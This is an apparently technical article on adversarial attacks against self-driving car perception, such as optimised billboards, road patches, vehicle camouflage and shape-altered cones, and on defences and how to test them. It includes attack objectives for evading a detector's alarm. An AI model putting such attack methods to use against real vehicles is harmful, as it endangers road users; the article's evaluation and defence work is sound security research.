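A test has to cover both errors. The boards below are one way to do this on a closed road, with dummies in place of pedestrians.

| Board | Correct response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard temporary detour sign at a blocked lane | Follow the detour | The defence blocks text that the car must obey |
| The same words on a billboard, with the lane open | Continue | The system treats any text as a command |
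| A sign reading "Proceed" at an occupied crossing | Stop | Text overrides a visible hazard |
| Unrelated words in the same colours | Continue | The board's appearance matters more than its meaning |
| Blank board | Continue | The car has an ordinary fault |

The tester should repeat the boards with text in several colours and languages, and report the share of genuine signs the car obeys separately from the share of false signs it follows. With a combined score, a car that ignores every sign could get the same mark as a car that obeys every sign.

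## Hardening the camera model and testing the defence

A rule about which signs to obey does nothing against a pattern that has no words. A developer can make the camera model resist such patterns by changing what it receives, how it learns, or what the software does with its output. Few researchers have tried this for steering. Li and colleagues list 16 defences for visual perception, none of which protects a steering model. Eight change the training, and eight check inputs or outputs while the model runs.

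### Showing the model only the road

The simplest defence against a billboard is to cut it out of the image. Zhou and colleagues attribute Dave_V3's smaller errors to training on road-only images and to dropout. Those errors averaged between 0.44 and 25 degrees, depending on the scene.

A billboard can't affect the steering if the software crops it out of every image before the network receives it, although a very bright board might still alter the camera's automatic exposure. If the developer crops only the training images, the network later receives billboards that it never learned to ignore, and nothing limits its response to them. The 25-degree error shows that in at least one scene, the billboard's pixels still reached Dave_V3.

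A tester can check a crop by pasting several very different pictures onto the billboard in recorded frames and comparing the steering angles, without optimising anything. If the angles differ at all, part of the board is inside the crop.

On a flat road, anything higher than the camera appears above the horizon and anything lower appears below it. A crop that keeps only the image below the horizon therefore removes any billboard whose lower edge is higher than the camera, at every distance. It wouldn't remove a 4-foot board standing on the ground, which would be entirely below the horizon for a camera 1.4 metres up. The crop also moves with the car, so if the nose rises by one degree, it takes in objects 30 metres away that are up to half a metre above the camera's height.

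Cropping doesn't help against a pattern on the road, because the crop keeps the road. The dirt-like patches that Sato and colleagues used against lane-centring software would stay in view, and so would painted lines. They might even have more effect, because if the crop keeps 40% of the image, a patch that filled 2% of the original fills 5% of the crop.

A car can't ignore the roadside. It has to see signs, traffic lights and pedestrians about to step out. On a road without lane lines, the verge may be the only cue to where the road ends, and NVIDIA's network steered partly by it. A developer could give the steering network a narrow crop and let a separate detector see the whole image. A billboard could then no longer affect the steering directly, but it could still fool the detector.

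### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, adds attacked images to the training data. In its general form, it looks for the network parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L\big(y_i,\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

Here x_i is a training image, y_i is the correct output, δ_i is the change an attacker makes and ε limits its size. The inner part finds the change that most increases the loss L. The outer part adjusts the network to reduce the loss on those attacked images. Training alternates between the two, so each attack targets the latest version of the network.

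In the toy steering model from the start, an attacker could move the angle by ε·m·n, so training against the attack tends to reduce the average weight m. Halving the weights from 0.05 to 0.025 cuts the 20-degree error to 10 degrees, but it also halves the response to real lane lines unless training keeps the weights that matter for them.

In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial training to UniAD and VAD, end-to-end models with internal stages for perception, prediction and planning. Their method, MA2T, adds noise to the camera image and to the input of each stage. They chose all the noise to increase the model's total loss, because noise aimed at each stage's own loss might have conflicting effects. MA2T also adjusts the weight given to each stage's loss during training.

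The inner attack takes five steps, so each update needs about six passes through the network instead of one. For UniAD, one round through the training data took a day on eight large graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues therefore started from the already trained model and ran three rounds. Two more rounds would have reduced the error under attack by only 4 centimetres.

The measure is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds. In the table, the attacker has full access to the model. The gradient attack in the third row takes five smaller steps instead of one large one, and AutoAttack combines several attack methods.

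| Attack | UniAD, original | UniAD with MA2T | VAD, original | VAD with MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 2.18 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

MA2T reduces UniAD's error by 0.77 metres under AutoAttack but increases it by 0.20 metres when there is no attack. It therefore lowers the average error only if the car is under attack more than about a fifth of the time. It can be worthwhile even if attacks are rarer than that, because one large error can do more harm than many small ones. But the developer still has to show that the extra 20 centimetres doesn't cause accidents on ordinary drives.

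The case for using MA2T on VAD is weak. MA2T adds 0.35 metres of error without an attack and removes at most 0.11 metres under attack. In two rows of the table, the original VAD planned better under attack than the defended VAD did without one. The defended model's figures are also hard to believe, because two of the attacks lower its error from 1.08 metres to 0.94 and 0.89. Either the figure without an attack is wrong or the attacks were far from the worst case. Zhang and colleagues describe an improvement of 0.58 metres for VAD, which their table doesn't support.

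They also designed attacks specifically against MA2T that add noise inside the model. The most severe one aimed all of the noise at the planned path. MA2T reduced UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies that about 2.5 metres remained. These attacks are harsher than a physical one in that respect, because a roadside object can't inject noise inside the network.

For the closed-loop test, Zhang and colleagues added one fixed noise pattern to the camera images in CARLA. The driving score is out of 100.

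| Model | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | MA2T, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| VAD | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |

The attack lowered UniAD's score by only 1.5 points, so there was little for the defence to recover. For VAD, the table shows that MA2T recovered about 80% of the lost points, but the paper's text gives the defended score as 26.87, which would mean it recovered only 10%. Some of the detailed results are doubtful too. The defended UniAD has exactly the same success rate, 27.41%, for emergency braking and for traffic signs, which is well above the original model's rate for either without an attack. The table has no scores for the defended models without an attack, so it doesn't show how much the training worsens actual driving.

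Even without an attack, MA2T lowered the planning error by an average of 0.15 metres on images with simulated snow, frost, spatter and similar faults.

None of this tested a printed object. The noise covered the whole image within a limit on each pixel, whereas a billboard changes a small area as strongly as the printer allows. To train against billboards, a developer would restrict the inner attack to one pattern Δ, projected into every frame as in DeepBillboard:

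$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\Delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,\,f_\theta(x_i+p_i(\Delta))\big)$$

This would be slow because DeepBillboard's pattern was still improving after several hundred iterations, and the developer would need new patterns for many roads as the network changed. Reusing each pattern for a while would save time, but the network might then learn to resist only those patterns.

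### Flagging an attacked image

Another defence is to have a second network check each image and raise an alarm, rather than make the model itself resist the attack. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, built such a detector after testing how three attacks on the camera, all applied digitally rather than physically, affected driving. The first simulates sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture. The second adds faint ghost objects to the image, and the third simulates electromagnetic interference that leaves coloured strips across it.

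Two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove the same 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator. Both models also had lidar, which the attacks did not target. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation.

| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
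| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, six settings | 1.1 to 60 | 35 to 70 |
| Interference, nine settings | 0.3 to 100 | 12.6 to 100 |

Continuous blur was clearly disastrous for both models. The smaller differences in score are much weaker evidence, because each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. Transfuser scored 36 with blur in every 11th frame because of two collisions, and one fewer would have made it 60. Stronger attacks didn't always produce worse results. With medium interference, Transfuser scored 100 when the attack hit every fourth frame but 21.6 when it hit every 11th. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the timing matters, but with a single score for each setting, ordinary variation between simulator runs could explain the difference just as well.

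The AD2 detector receives the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. It checks for disagreements between the cameras and sudden changes from the previous images, then labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. Sahu and colleagues trained it on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled every test sample correctly, including all 1,780 normal ones. An earlier detector, CyberDet, got 98.1% right. AD2 has about a twentieth as many parameters as CyberDet and takes 0.16 milliseconds per check, which is fast enough for use in a car.

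The perfect score applies only to attacks that the detector had seen in training. Sahu and colleagues also tried to find attacked images by looking for unusual ones, without teaching the software what the attacks looked like. The blurred images partly stood out, but those with ghost objects or interference were mixed in with normal driving images. AD2 could therefore miss a new kind of attack.

A printed billboard would be particularly hard for a detector like AD2, which learned to spot images that don't fit together. The board is a real object, so it appears in the right place in each camera and moves smoothly from one frame to the next.

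### Finding the patch and covering it

A more selective defence searches the image for a suspicious area and covers it before the driving model receives the image. Covering an adversarial billboard in plain white, for example, should leave something like the blank board, which Dave_V1 drove past in an almost straight line. The car could also keep driving, whereas a defence that raises an alarm still needs a rule for what the car does next.

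*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 object detectors, using 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. The detector's accuracy on the attacked object was a much better measure of protection than how accurately the defence found the patch, which was a poor one. A defence can find the whole patch but also cover part of the stop sign, for example. For a steering model, the equivalent is to measure the steering error after the defence covers the billboard, rather than how much of the billboard it covered.

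Training on the varied patches in this collection raised the average precision of existing defences by 15.09 percentage points. Many defences still failed against attacks designed to get past them. Defences that have complex or random components, or that rely on properties all patches share, resisted these attacks relatively well.

Ordinary advertisements are also bright, detailed and unlike their surroundings, so this kind of defence may mask them too. Masking a billboard does no harm, but masking a temporary road sign or the brightly marked back of an ambulance could be dangerous.

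### Guaranteeing an answer by masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain images, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever the patch's pattern or position. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, and the defence doesn't have to recognise the patch.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) describe one for image classifiers in *PatchCleanser*. It covers one part of the image after another and compares the resulting labels. If the masks are large enough and close enough together, at least one of them hides the whole patch. As *PatchCURE* (2023) explains, each mask has to be at least

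$$m=p+s-1$$

squares wide, where p is the width of the largest patch and s is the step from one mask position to the next.

Take an image of 5 by 5 squares and a patch of up to 2 by 2. With a step of two, the masks are 3 by 3, and four of them, one in each corner, are enough to cover any such patch. Suppose the image shows a stop sign and the attacker's patch is in the top left corner. The classifier might then give these labels:

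| First mask | Label | Labels when a second mask is added |
|---|---|---|
| Top left (hides the patch) | Stop | Stop every time |
| Top right | Yield | Stop with the top left mask, Yield with the others |
| Bottom left | Speed limit | Not needed |
| Bottom right | Speed limit | Not needed |

The labels disagree, so the program checks each one that differs from the majority. "Yield" changes when the top left mask is added and hides the patch, so the program rejects it. "Stop" stays the same whichever second mask is added, so the program returns it, even though most of the first labels were "Speed limit".

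This works if the classifier gives the correct label for the clean image under every pair of masks. It then gives the correct label whenever one mask hides the patch, wherever the second mask is placed. Any wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If no label passes, the program returns the majority label, which must then be correct.

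The masks also hide much of the real image. In the example, two of them can cover 17 of the 25 squares, and the classifier still has to recognise the sign. With a step of one, the masks shrink to 2 by 2 and a pair covers at most eight squares, but the program needs 16 masks instead of four.

More masks take more time. With 36 masks, every ordinary image requires 36 runs of the classifier, and each label that differs from the majority requires up to 36 more. If each run takes 5 milliseconds and they run one after another, the first round takes 180 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 metres in that time. Running the masks in parallel is faster but needs more computing power.

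On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, similar to good undefended classifiers. It could guarantee the correct label for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. This 62.1% is its certified robust accuracy, which *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Attacks on the remaining images may still fail, but there is no proof that they will.

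The certificate also requires the correct label, which is not available on the road. The 62.1% is therefore an estimate of how often the defence would hold on similar images, and does not guarantee that it will hold on the image in front of the car.

A billboard breaks several of the conditions. In Zhou and colleagues' scenes, it filled up to 8% of the image, so it would exceed a 2% limit as the car got close, which is often when the pattern has the most effect. Xiang and colleagues also analysed rectangular patches and pairs of patches, but covering larger patches, or more of them, takes larger masks or more of them.

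A steering model also outputs an angle rather than a label. Each mask would change the angle slightly, so the outputs would almost never match exactly. A developer could count angles within one degree of each other as agreeing, but would have to prove a new guarantee for that rule. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the masking to images with several labels, which is closer to a street scene, but it doesn't give positions or a path. No mask can recover a sign that the attacker has completely covered.

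### Attacking the defence

A common mistake is to test a defended model with patterns made for the undefended one. Those patterns depend on the old weights, so any retraining might weaken them. A useful control is a second copy of the undefended model, retrained from a different random start. If the old patterns also fail on that copy, their failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

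A fair test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the pattern to get past it. For a billboard and an alarm, the attacker could look for the pattern that solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[e_i(\Delta)-\lambda\,D_i(\Delta)\big]$$

Here e_i is the steering-angle error in the intended direction in frame i, D_i is the detector's estimate that the frame is under attack, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. The tester should try several values of λ. Suppose a pattern made with λ = 0 causes an error of 15 degrees and triggers the alarm in 90% of frames, while one made with a larger λ causes 9 degrees and triggers it in 2%. The defence has then reduced the error an attacker can cause unnoticed to about 9 degrees, but the 90% figure alone would not show that an error of this size is still possible.

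Sahu and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker. They argue that such an attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. This is reasonable for their three attacks, but it doesn't apply to a billboard, because a printer can easily reproduce a precise pattern.

If the defence makes random choices, the attacker should average over many of them, just as expectation over transformation averages over views. The tester should also confirm that the attack works. A stronger attack should cause at least as much error as a weaker one, and an attack should never improve the driving, but the VAD figures above fail that check.

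| Defence | What the adaptive attacker changes | What to include that the developer didn't use | What to measure without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-only input | Moves the pattern into the crop | Road patches; low boards; the back of a vehicle | Lane keeping without painted lines; missed signs |
| Adversarial training | Computes a new pattern from the new weights | Surfaces and pattern sizes absent from training | Path error and safety-driver interventions |
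| Alarm | Adds the alarm to the objective | Printed objects; other kinds of image change | False alarms per hour and what the car does after each |
| Covering or masking | Exceeds the size limit or uses two patches | Patterns on signs and vehicles as well as billboards | Real objects covered by mistake; added delay |

The third column should also include new types of attack. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters the internal steps of an image generator instead of adding noise to each pixel. It reports that images made to fool one driving model can also fool others. The attack is digital, but it could show whether a network trained on one type of noise also resists other types of attack.

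Filling in the last column requires a driving test, because accuracy on single images may not show the effect on driving. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) argues this for lane detectors and proposes judging them by the driving that results from their output. It offers two measures, one using a series of frames and the other using only the current frame.

Interfuser has a safety controller that limits its commands, and Sahu and colleagues credit this for its smaller losses under attack. But even without an attack, it drove so slowly and stopped so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route, a drawback that only a driving test can reveal.

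### Counting false alarms

At 30 frames a second, one false alarm in a million frames means one about every nine hours of driving (33,333 seconds). If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, they would have almost 11,000 false alarms a day in total.

AD2's test is far too small to establish even that rate. AD2 raised no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, which shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.17%, assuming the samples are independent. At 30 frames a second, that could still mean a false alarm every 20 seconds. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million independent frames without a false alarm, or 28 hours of video. Because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, the tester would actually need many times more video, recorded on many different roads.

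Real attacks are also rare. If a car met an adversarial object once in 10,000 hours and the detector always spotted it, a false alarm every nine hours or so would still mean more than 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Sahu and colleagues suggest an alarm could make the car stop safely or switch to a simpler backup controller. Stopping on a motorway every nine hours would probably be more dangerous than the attacks, so the response to a single alarm has to be mild, such as slowing down slightly and relying more on other sensors.

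Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than it seems to, because false alarms are often caused by something in the scene, such as an unusual advertisement, that stays in view for seconds and can trigger the alarm in every frame. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur only once in a trillion pairs of frames.

Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep setting off the alarm in a defence that can only detect attacks, and a driverless car then has nobody to take over. The tester should therefore also optimise a billboard to set off the alarm, and count any dangerous stop as a successful attack.

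## Checking the camera against time, maps and other sensors

A car can also compare the camera's output with other evidence, such as earlier frames, a stored map or a lidar scan. In principle, an attacker then has to fool every source at once. The added difficulty depends on how the software combines the sources and whether one object can fool several of them.

### What a second source is worth

Adding a sensor to a car can make one kind of attack easier. Suppose an attack fools the camera 10% of the time and the lidar 10% of the time, independently. If the car treats an object as real when either sensor detects it, an attack that hides an object has to fool both, which happens 1% of the time. An attack that makes a fake object appear only has to fool one, which happens 19% of the time. If the car requires both sensors to agree, the two rates swap. With three such sensors and a majority vote,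 each kind of attack succeeds 2.8% of the time.

If failures are not independent, the benefit shrinks. When each source fails with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the chance that both fail is

$$P_{both}=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

| Correlation ρ | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 0.1% of the time |
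|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% (10 times rarer than a single failure) | 0.0001% (1,000 times rarer) |
| 0.1 | 1.9% (5.3 times rarer) | 0.01% (10 times rarer) |
| 0.5 | 5.5% (1.8 times rarer) | 0.05% (twice as rare) |
| 1 | 10% (no benefit) | 0.1% (no benefit) |

With reliable sensors, even a correlation of 0.1 between their failures removes most of the benefit of cross-checking them. A carmaker can't use ordinary driving data to work out how correlated the failures will be under attack, because an attacker looks for an object that makes the sources fail together.

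### Successive frames

Earlier frames are the least independent check, because they come from the same camera and show the same object. Comparing them catches errors that appear in only some frames, such as those from most of the 2017 stop-sign patterns. It helps much less against DeepBillboard, which optimises its pattern over the car's whole approach to the billboard.

Nassi and colleagues put a stop sign into a video advertisement for half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames per second. A car that waited for a full second of steady detections would ignore that sign, but at 50 km/h it would also travel 14 metres before reacting to a real one. Checking against earlier frames fails when those frames are out of date because the scene has suddenly changed, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van or a road worker turns a sign from "Slow" to "Stop".

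Comparing the camera's distance estimates with the car's own speed is a better, more independent check than a vote over frames, because a roadside object can't change the wheel-speed reading. Suppose the software estimates a stop sign's distance from its apparent size, assuming that every stop sign is 75 centimetres wide. A 25-centimetre picture of a sign on a screen 10 metres away then looks like a real sign 30 metres away. After the car has driven 5 metres, a real sign would look 1.2 times as wide, but the picture looks twice as wide. This check doesn't catch a life-size picture, and it doesn't help a steering model that never estimates distances.

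Attackers can also target the software that follows objects from frame to frame. Khan and colleagues describe attacks that shift the tracked box away from the object's true position, and others that create so many false boxes that tracking slows down.

### Limits on steering

Software can refuse steering commands that are too sharp for the car's speed. In the car assumed earlier, with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and a 15:1 steering ratio, a sideways acceleration limit of 3 m/s² would let the steering wheel turn about 87 degrees at 20 mph. DeepBillboard's 19.8-degree error threshold and its 8.88-degree average error on the sunny day are both well within this limit if they are steering-wheel angles, but the limit would block both if they are road-wheel angles.

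A car that stays within the sideways acceleration limit of 3 m/s² can still leave a highway lane in 0.7 seconds. In that time it can move 0.735 metres sideways, the distance Sato and colleagues give for leaving the lane. To give the driver 2.5 seconds to react, the limit would have to be about 0.235 m/s². A car travelling at 65 mph could then not follow any bend with a radius below about 3.6 kilometres.

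A fixed limit is therefore either too loose to keep the car in its lane or too strict for ordinary bends. It is still useful against sudden, violent errors, though a strict limit could prevent an emergency swerve or stop the car from following a sharp temporary lane at roadworks. To catch smaller errors, the software has to compare the steering with the road's actual shape, obtained from a source other than the camera.

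### A stored map

A map can supply the shape of the road. On a straight road, a steady 8.88-degree error at the steering wheel would send the car around a curve with a radius of about 260 metres, which clearly conflicts with the map. The software has to allow for small corrections and for passing a parked van, so comparing the car's planned positions with the lane makes more sense than comparing steering angles.

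A map that marks signs and lanes could also expose a hidden stop sign, a 35 mph limit misread as 85, or a false lane leading into oncoming traffic. It can't confirm whether a pedestrian, a vehicle or a fallen load is really there.

At roadworks, the map may be wrong and the camera right. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is new or temporary and one in a million is part of an attack. A car that always trusted the map over the camera would ignore 1,000 genuine signs for every attack it stopped. As with text on signs, a better rule is to choose the more cautious reading, such as the lower of two speed limits. The car would then reject the false 85 mph limit and obey a temporary lower one, but an attacker could still slow it down with a false sign. For lanes there may be no obviously cautious choice, because the lane on the map could lead into a work zone, and the one the camera sees could be false and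 lead into oncoming traffic. The car may have to slow down and use the positions of cones and barriers to decide.

Checking the camera against a map is only as reliable as the car's estimate of its own position. If the car finds its position by matching camera images to the map, the camera and the position estimate are not independent. Khan and colleagues list a 2024 attack in which a patch on the road disrupts camera-based positioning. Two of the seven studies they found on attacking combined sensors target the car's position estimate, one by faking satellite signals.

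### Two cameras and repeated patterns

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and measures distance from the shift of each point between the two images. If f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and d is the shift in pixels, the distance to the point is

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

The software has to find the same point in both images, and a repeated pattern offers several equally good matches. If a flat surface facing the camera has a pattern that repeats every P metres, and the software is wrong by n repeats, it calculates the distance as

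$$Z'=Z\,\frac{B}{B+nP}$$

If a stereo camera's lenses are 30 centimetres apart and a surface has a pattern that repeats every 10 centimetres, the surface could appear 7.5 or 15 metres away when it is 10 metres away. The ratio of apparent to true distance is the same at every distance, so the error can persist without jumps as the car approaches, and comparing frames may not reveal it. To a car travelling at 50 km/h, a parked car that always appeared at three-quarters of its true distance would seem to be moving in the same direction at 12.5 km/h, a believable speed for a vehicle.

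The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that this problem affected several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Roadworks contain many striped boards and rows of barriers, so testers should include them in their tests.

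The announcement gives no success rates, and other work suggests that repetition alone isn't always enough to fool a stereo system. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a stereo system placed a simple repeated patch at 7.1 metres when it was 7 metres away. The vulnerability may depend on the pattern, its surroundings and the stereo system, so a tester can't infer one system's behaviour from another's. The Florida team also developed defences. It changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and it modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

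Besides repetition, camouflage and visual illusions can mislead a stereo camera. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) designed a camouflage for a whole vehicle that makes stereo models blend the vehicle into the background. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found stereo matching highly susceptible to visual illusions. A stereo camera may therefore fail to recognise a painted wall as flat, even though its two views contain the information needed to do so.

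An error in one lens's view can corrupt the combined result even when the second lens is clean. In an experiment in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens produced a false surface about 2 metres ahead when the real one was 21 metres away. This attack requires tampering with the car.

### Cameras all round the car

Cars with cameras on every side often combine the images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of features laid out like a map of the ground around the car. The cameras are not independent checks on one another, because they mostly face different directions and a single network processes all the images. In a car with six cameras, only one or two may have a particular object in view.

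*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a camouflage that hides a car from bird's-eye-view perception models. A program generates the bird's-eye features for a scene with and without the car, then adjusts the car's paint so that the features at its location are closer to those of empty road. The program compares only the area around the car, about 3% of the grid. When it compared the whole grid, the camouflage had almost no effect.

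The researchers printed the camouflage, stuck it on a full-size Audi and photographed the car with a six-camera rig, collecting 150 samples at various distances and angles. They repeated this with the car in normal paint and with CNCA, a camouflage designed for ordinary single-camera detectors. The table gives the percentage of previously detected cars that the model no longer detected.

| Model | CNCA | Bird's-eye camouflage |
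|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to make the bird's-eye camouflage) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The average over the three models that Lyu and colleagues hadn't used was 51.2%, so the pattern transferred well. But the test had no ordinary colourful wrap as a control, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from unusual paint alone. The measure of success also favours the attacker, because a detection counted only if the overlap between the predicted box and the real one was at least half of their combined volume. For a 4.9-metre car, a box that was correct except for being 1.7 metres too far forward would count as a miss, though a planner would probably still brake for it.

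Lyu and colleagues retrained the models on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car. This raised BEVFormer-base's detection score from 0.191 to 0.615, almost matching its 0.618 with normal paint. But they tested it on the same camouflage, so the result doesn't show that the model would resist a new one. They also didn't test a moving car or one with lidar.

### What lidar adds

Lidar should be a more independent check because it measures shape instead of colour. Paint and stickers barely change its distance measurements, so it should still register a camouflaged car as a solid object. It could also show that a pedestrian on a billboard is flat, or that a stop sign is part of a much larger board.

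Lidar helps much less when a billboard changes the steering directly. It measures the flat board but not the picture on it. It can help only by measuring the shape of the lane and any obstacles, for instance by showing that the planned path crosses a kerb or hits a barrier. If only a painted line separates the lane from oncoming traffic, lidar may detect nothing in the car's way until another vehicle appears.

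Lidar measures the scene as it is now, so at roadworks it can locate new cones and barriers, but the car still needs the camera to read a "Road Closed" sign. A loose plastic sheet or a cloud of steam can produce lidar points that resemble a solid obstacle, and a car that acts on a detection from either sensor alone might brake for it.

Radar measures distance and speed and works well in fog and rain, but it has lower resolution than cameras and lidar. It can help confirm that a large object is ahead, but it can't read a sign.

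### A cone that both sensors missed

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether one object could fool both sensors. They changed its shape because a dent both moves the lidar points and alters the camera image. Their program started with a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface by up to 2 centimetres in each direction. It simulated the resulting lidar scan and photograph, then used the gradients of the camera and lidar networks to make the object harder to detect.

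One step had no usable gradient. The lidar networks divide space into cells and summarise the points in each cell, for example by their average height. A point is either in a cell or not, so a tiny movement usually changes nothing and occasionally causes a jump. Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no rule with a smooth approximation during the optimisation.

The tests covered four combinations of camera and lidar networks from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. An attack succeeded only if both networks missed the object 7 metres ahead, the paper's figure for braking distance at 25 mph. In 100 recorded road scenes per combination, the altered cone and a bench succeeded every time, and a child's toy car succeeded in 91% to 97%.

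Random dents of about the same average size hid the cone from both sensors in only 8% of scenes. A reliability test with worn or damaged cones could therefore suggest that the two sensors rarely fail together, even though an attacker can make them do so in every scene.

In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the ordinary cone in none. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so comparing frames or sensors would not have revealed a conflict. A map wouldn't have helped either, because it doesn't list temporary cones.

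The physical evidence is more limited. The only full-size test used a 75-centimetre cube and lidar alone. The lidar network detected the altered cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain one in 84 of 99. The test of both sensors together used a cone at about one-seventh scale on a printed road. The system missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and a plain one at 1 of 20, but those positions correspond to only 3 to 3.5 metres from a full-size car. The attack also required access to both networks, although patterns made for one combination of networks worked on another about 75% of the time. The Apollo software is now more than five years old, so these rates don't describe current cars.

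The best defence they tried, smoothing the sensor data, reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making ordinary cones harder to detect. They didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the smoothing. They suggest adding radar or sensors in different positions, but point out that changing an object's shape can affect radar too.

### How the software combines the sensors

Cao and colleagues tested late fusion, in which each sensor has its own network and fixed rules combine the finished detections. In early fusion, one network receives data from several sensors and learns how to use it, but the network is not guaranteed to rely on the lidar when the camera is wrong. Both driving models in Sahu and colleagues' tests had working lidar, yet they scored almost zero when the attack blurred every camera frame. A second sensor is a backup only if the car can drive, or at least stop,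 safely without the first.

Only seven of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed attacked such combinations. Three of the seven interfered with a single sensor or signal, and four with more than one. One 2024 study used an object that disrupted camera, lidar and radar together. Sixteen of the 48 propose combining sensors as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe. The review found no studies of attacks that degrade a car's perception gradually, which might escape a check for sudden disagreements.

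Khan and colleagues' own demonstration is weak evidence about fusion. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded camera image and matching points into the lidar data, and the model detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. But their background section describes the model, PointPillars, as using only lidar data, so the picture may not have influenced the result. They also created both signals digitally, so the test doesn't show that anyone could produce them on a road.

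### Camera-only and multi-sensor cars

Whether it is safer to combine cameras with lidar or to rely on cameras depends on the attack. Cao and colleagues name Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu Apollo as developers that combine the two, citing the companies' websites. Lyu and colleagues cite Tesla's page on Full Self-Driving as an example of a camera-based system.

| Attack | Camera-only car | Car with cameras and lidar |
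|---|---|---|
| Billboard that changes the steering | Needs a map or a separate lane check | Lidar helps if the path meets a kerb, barrier or obstacle |
| Altered traffic sign | Needs a map or other context | The same, because lidar can't read the sign |
| Picture that hides a wall, or camouflage on a car | Depends on how well the cameras judge depth | Lidar measures the real surface |
| Object with an optimised shape | May miss it | May also miss it, if the shape misleads both networks |
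| Laser aimed at the lidar | Has no lidar to attack | May register false points or lose real ones |

Lidar's clearest advantage is against obstacles whose appearance fools a camera but whose shape is ordinary. Mark Rober's painted-wall test is consistent with this, although the two cars it compared differed in more than their sensors. But extra sensors don't prevent every false stop. Nassi and colleagues' Tesla had radar and still braked for a stop sign shown on a screen.

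A fairer comparison would use one car with all the sensors and run its software on the same drives with and without lidar. The software would need separate training for each set-up, because a network that learned to use lidar may drive badly without it even when there is no attack.

The tester should also record each sensor's detections before the software combines them. Suppose the camera misses an object in 30 of 60 runs, the lidar misses it in 12, and both miss it in 11. If the failures were independent, both would miss it in only about six runs. If a detection by either sensor is enough to make the car brake, the lidar would trigger braking in 19 of the 30 runs where the camera failed, instead of the expected 24. By keeping the same kind of records on drives through real roadworks, the tester can also count how often each check overrules the camera when the camera was right.

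## Standards, law and reporting for cars on the road

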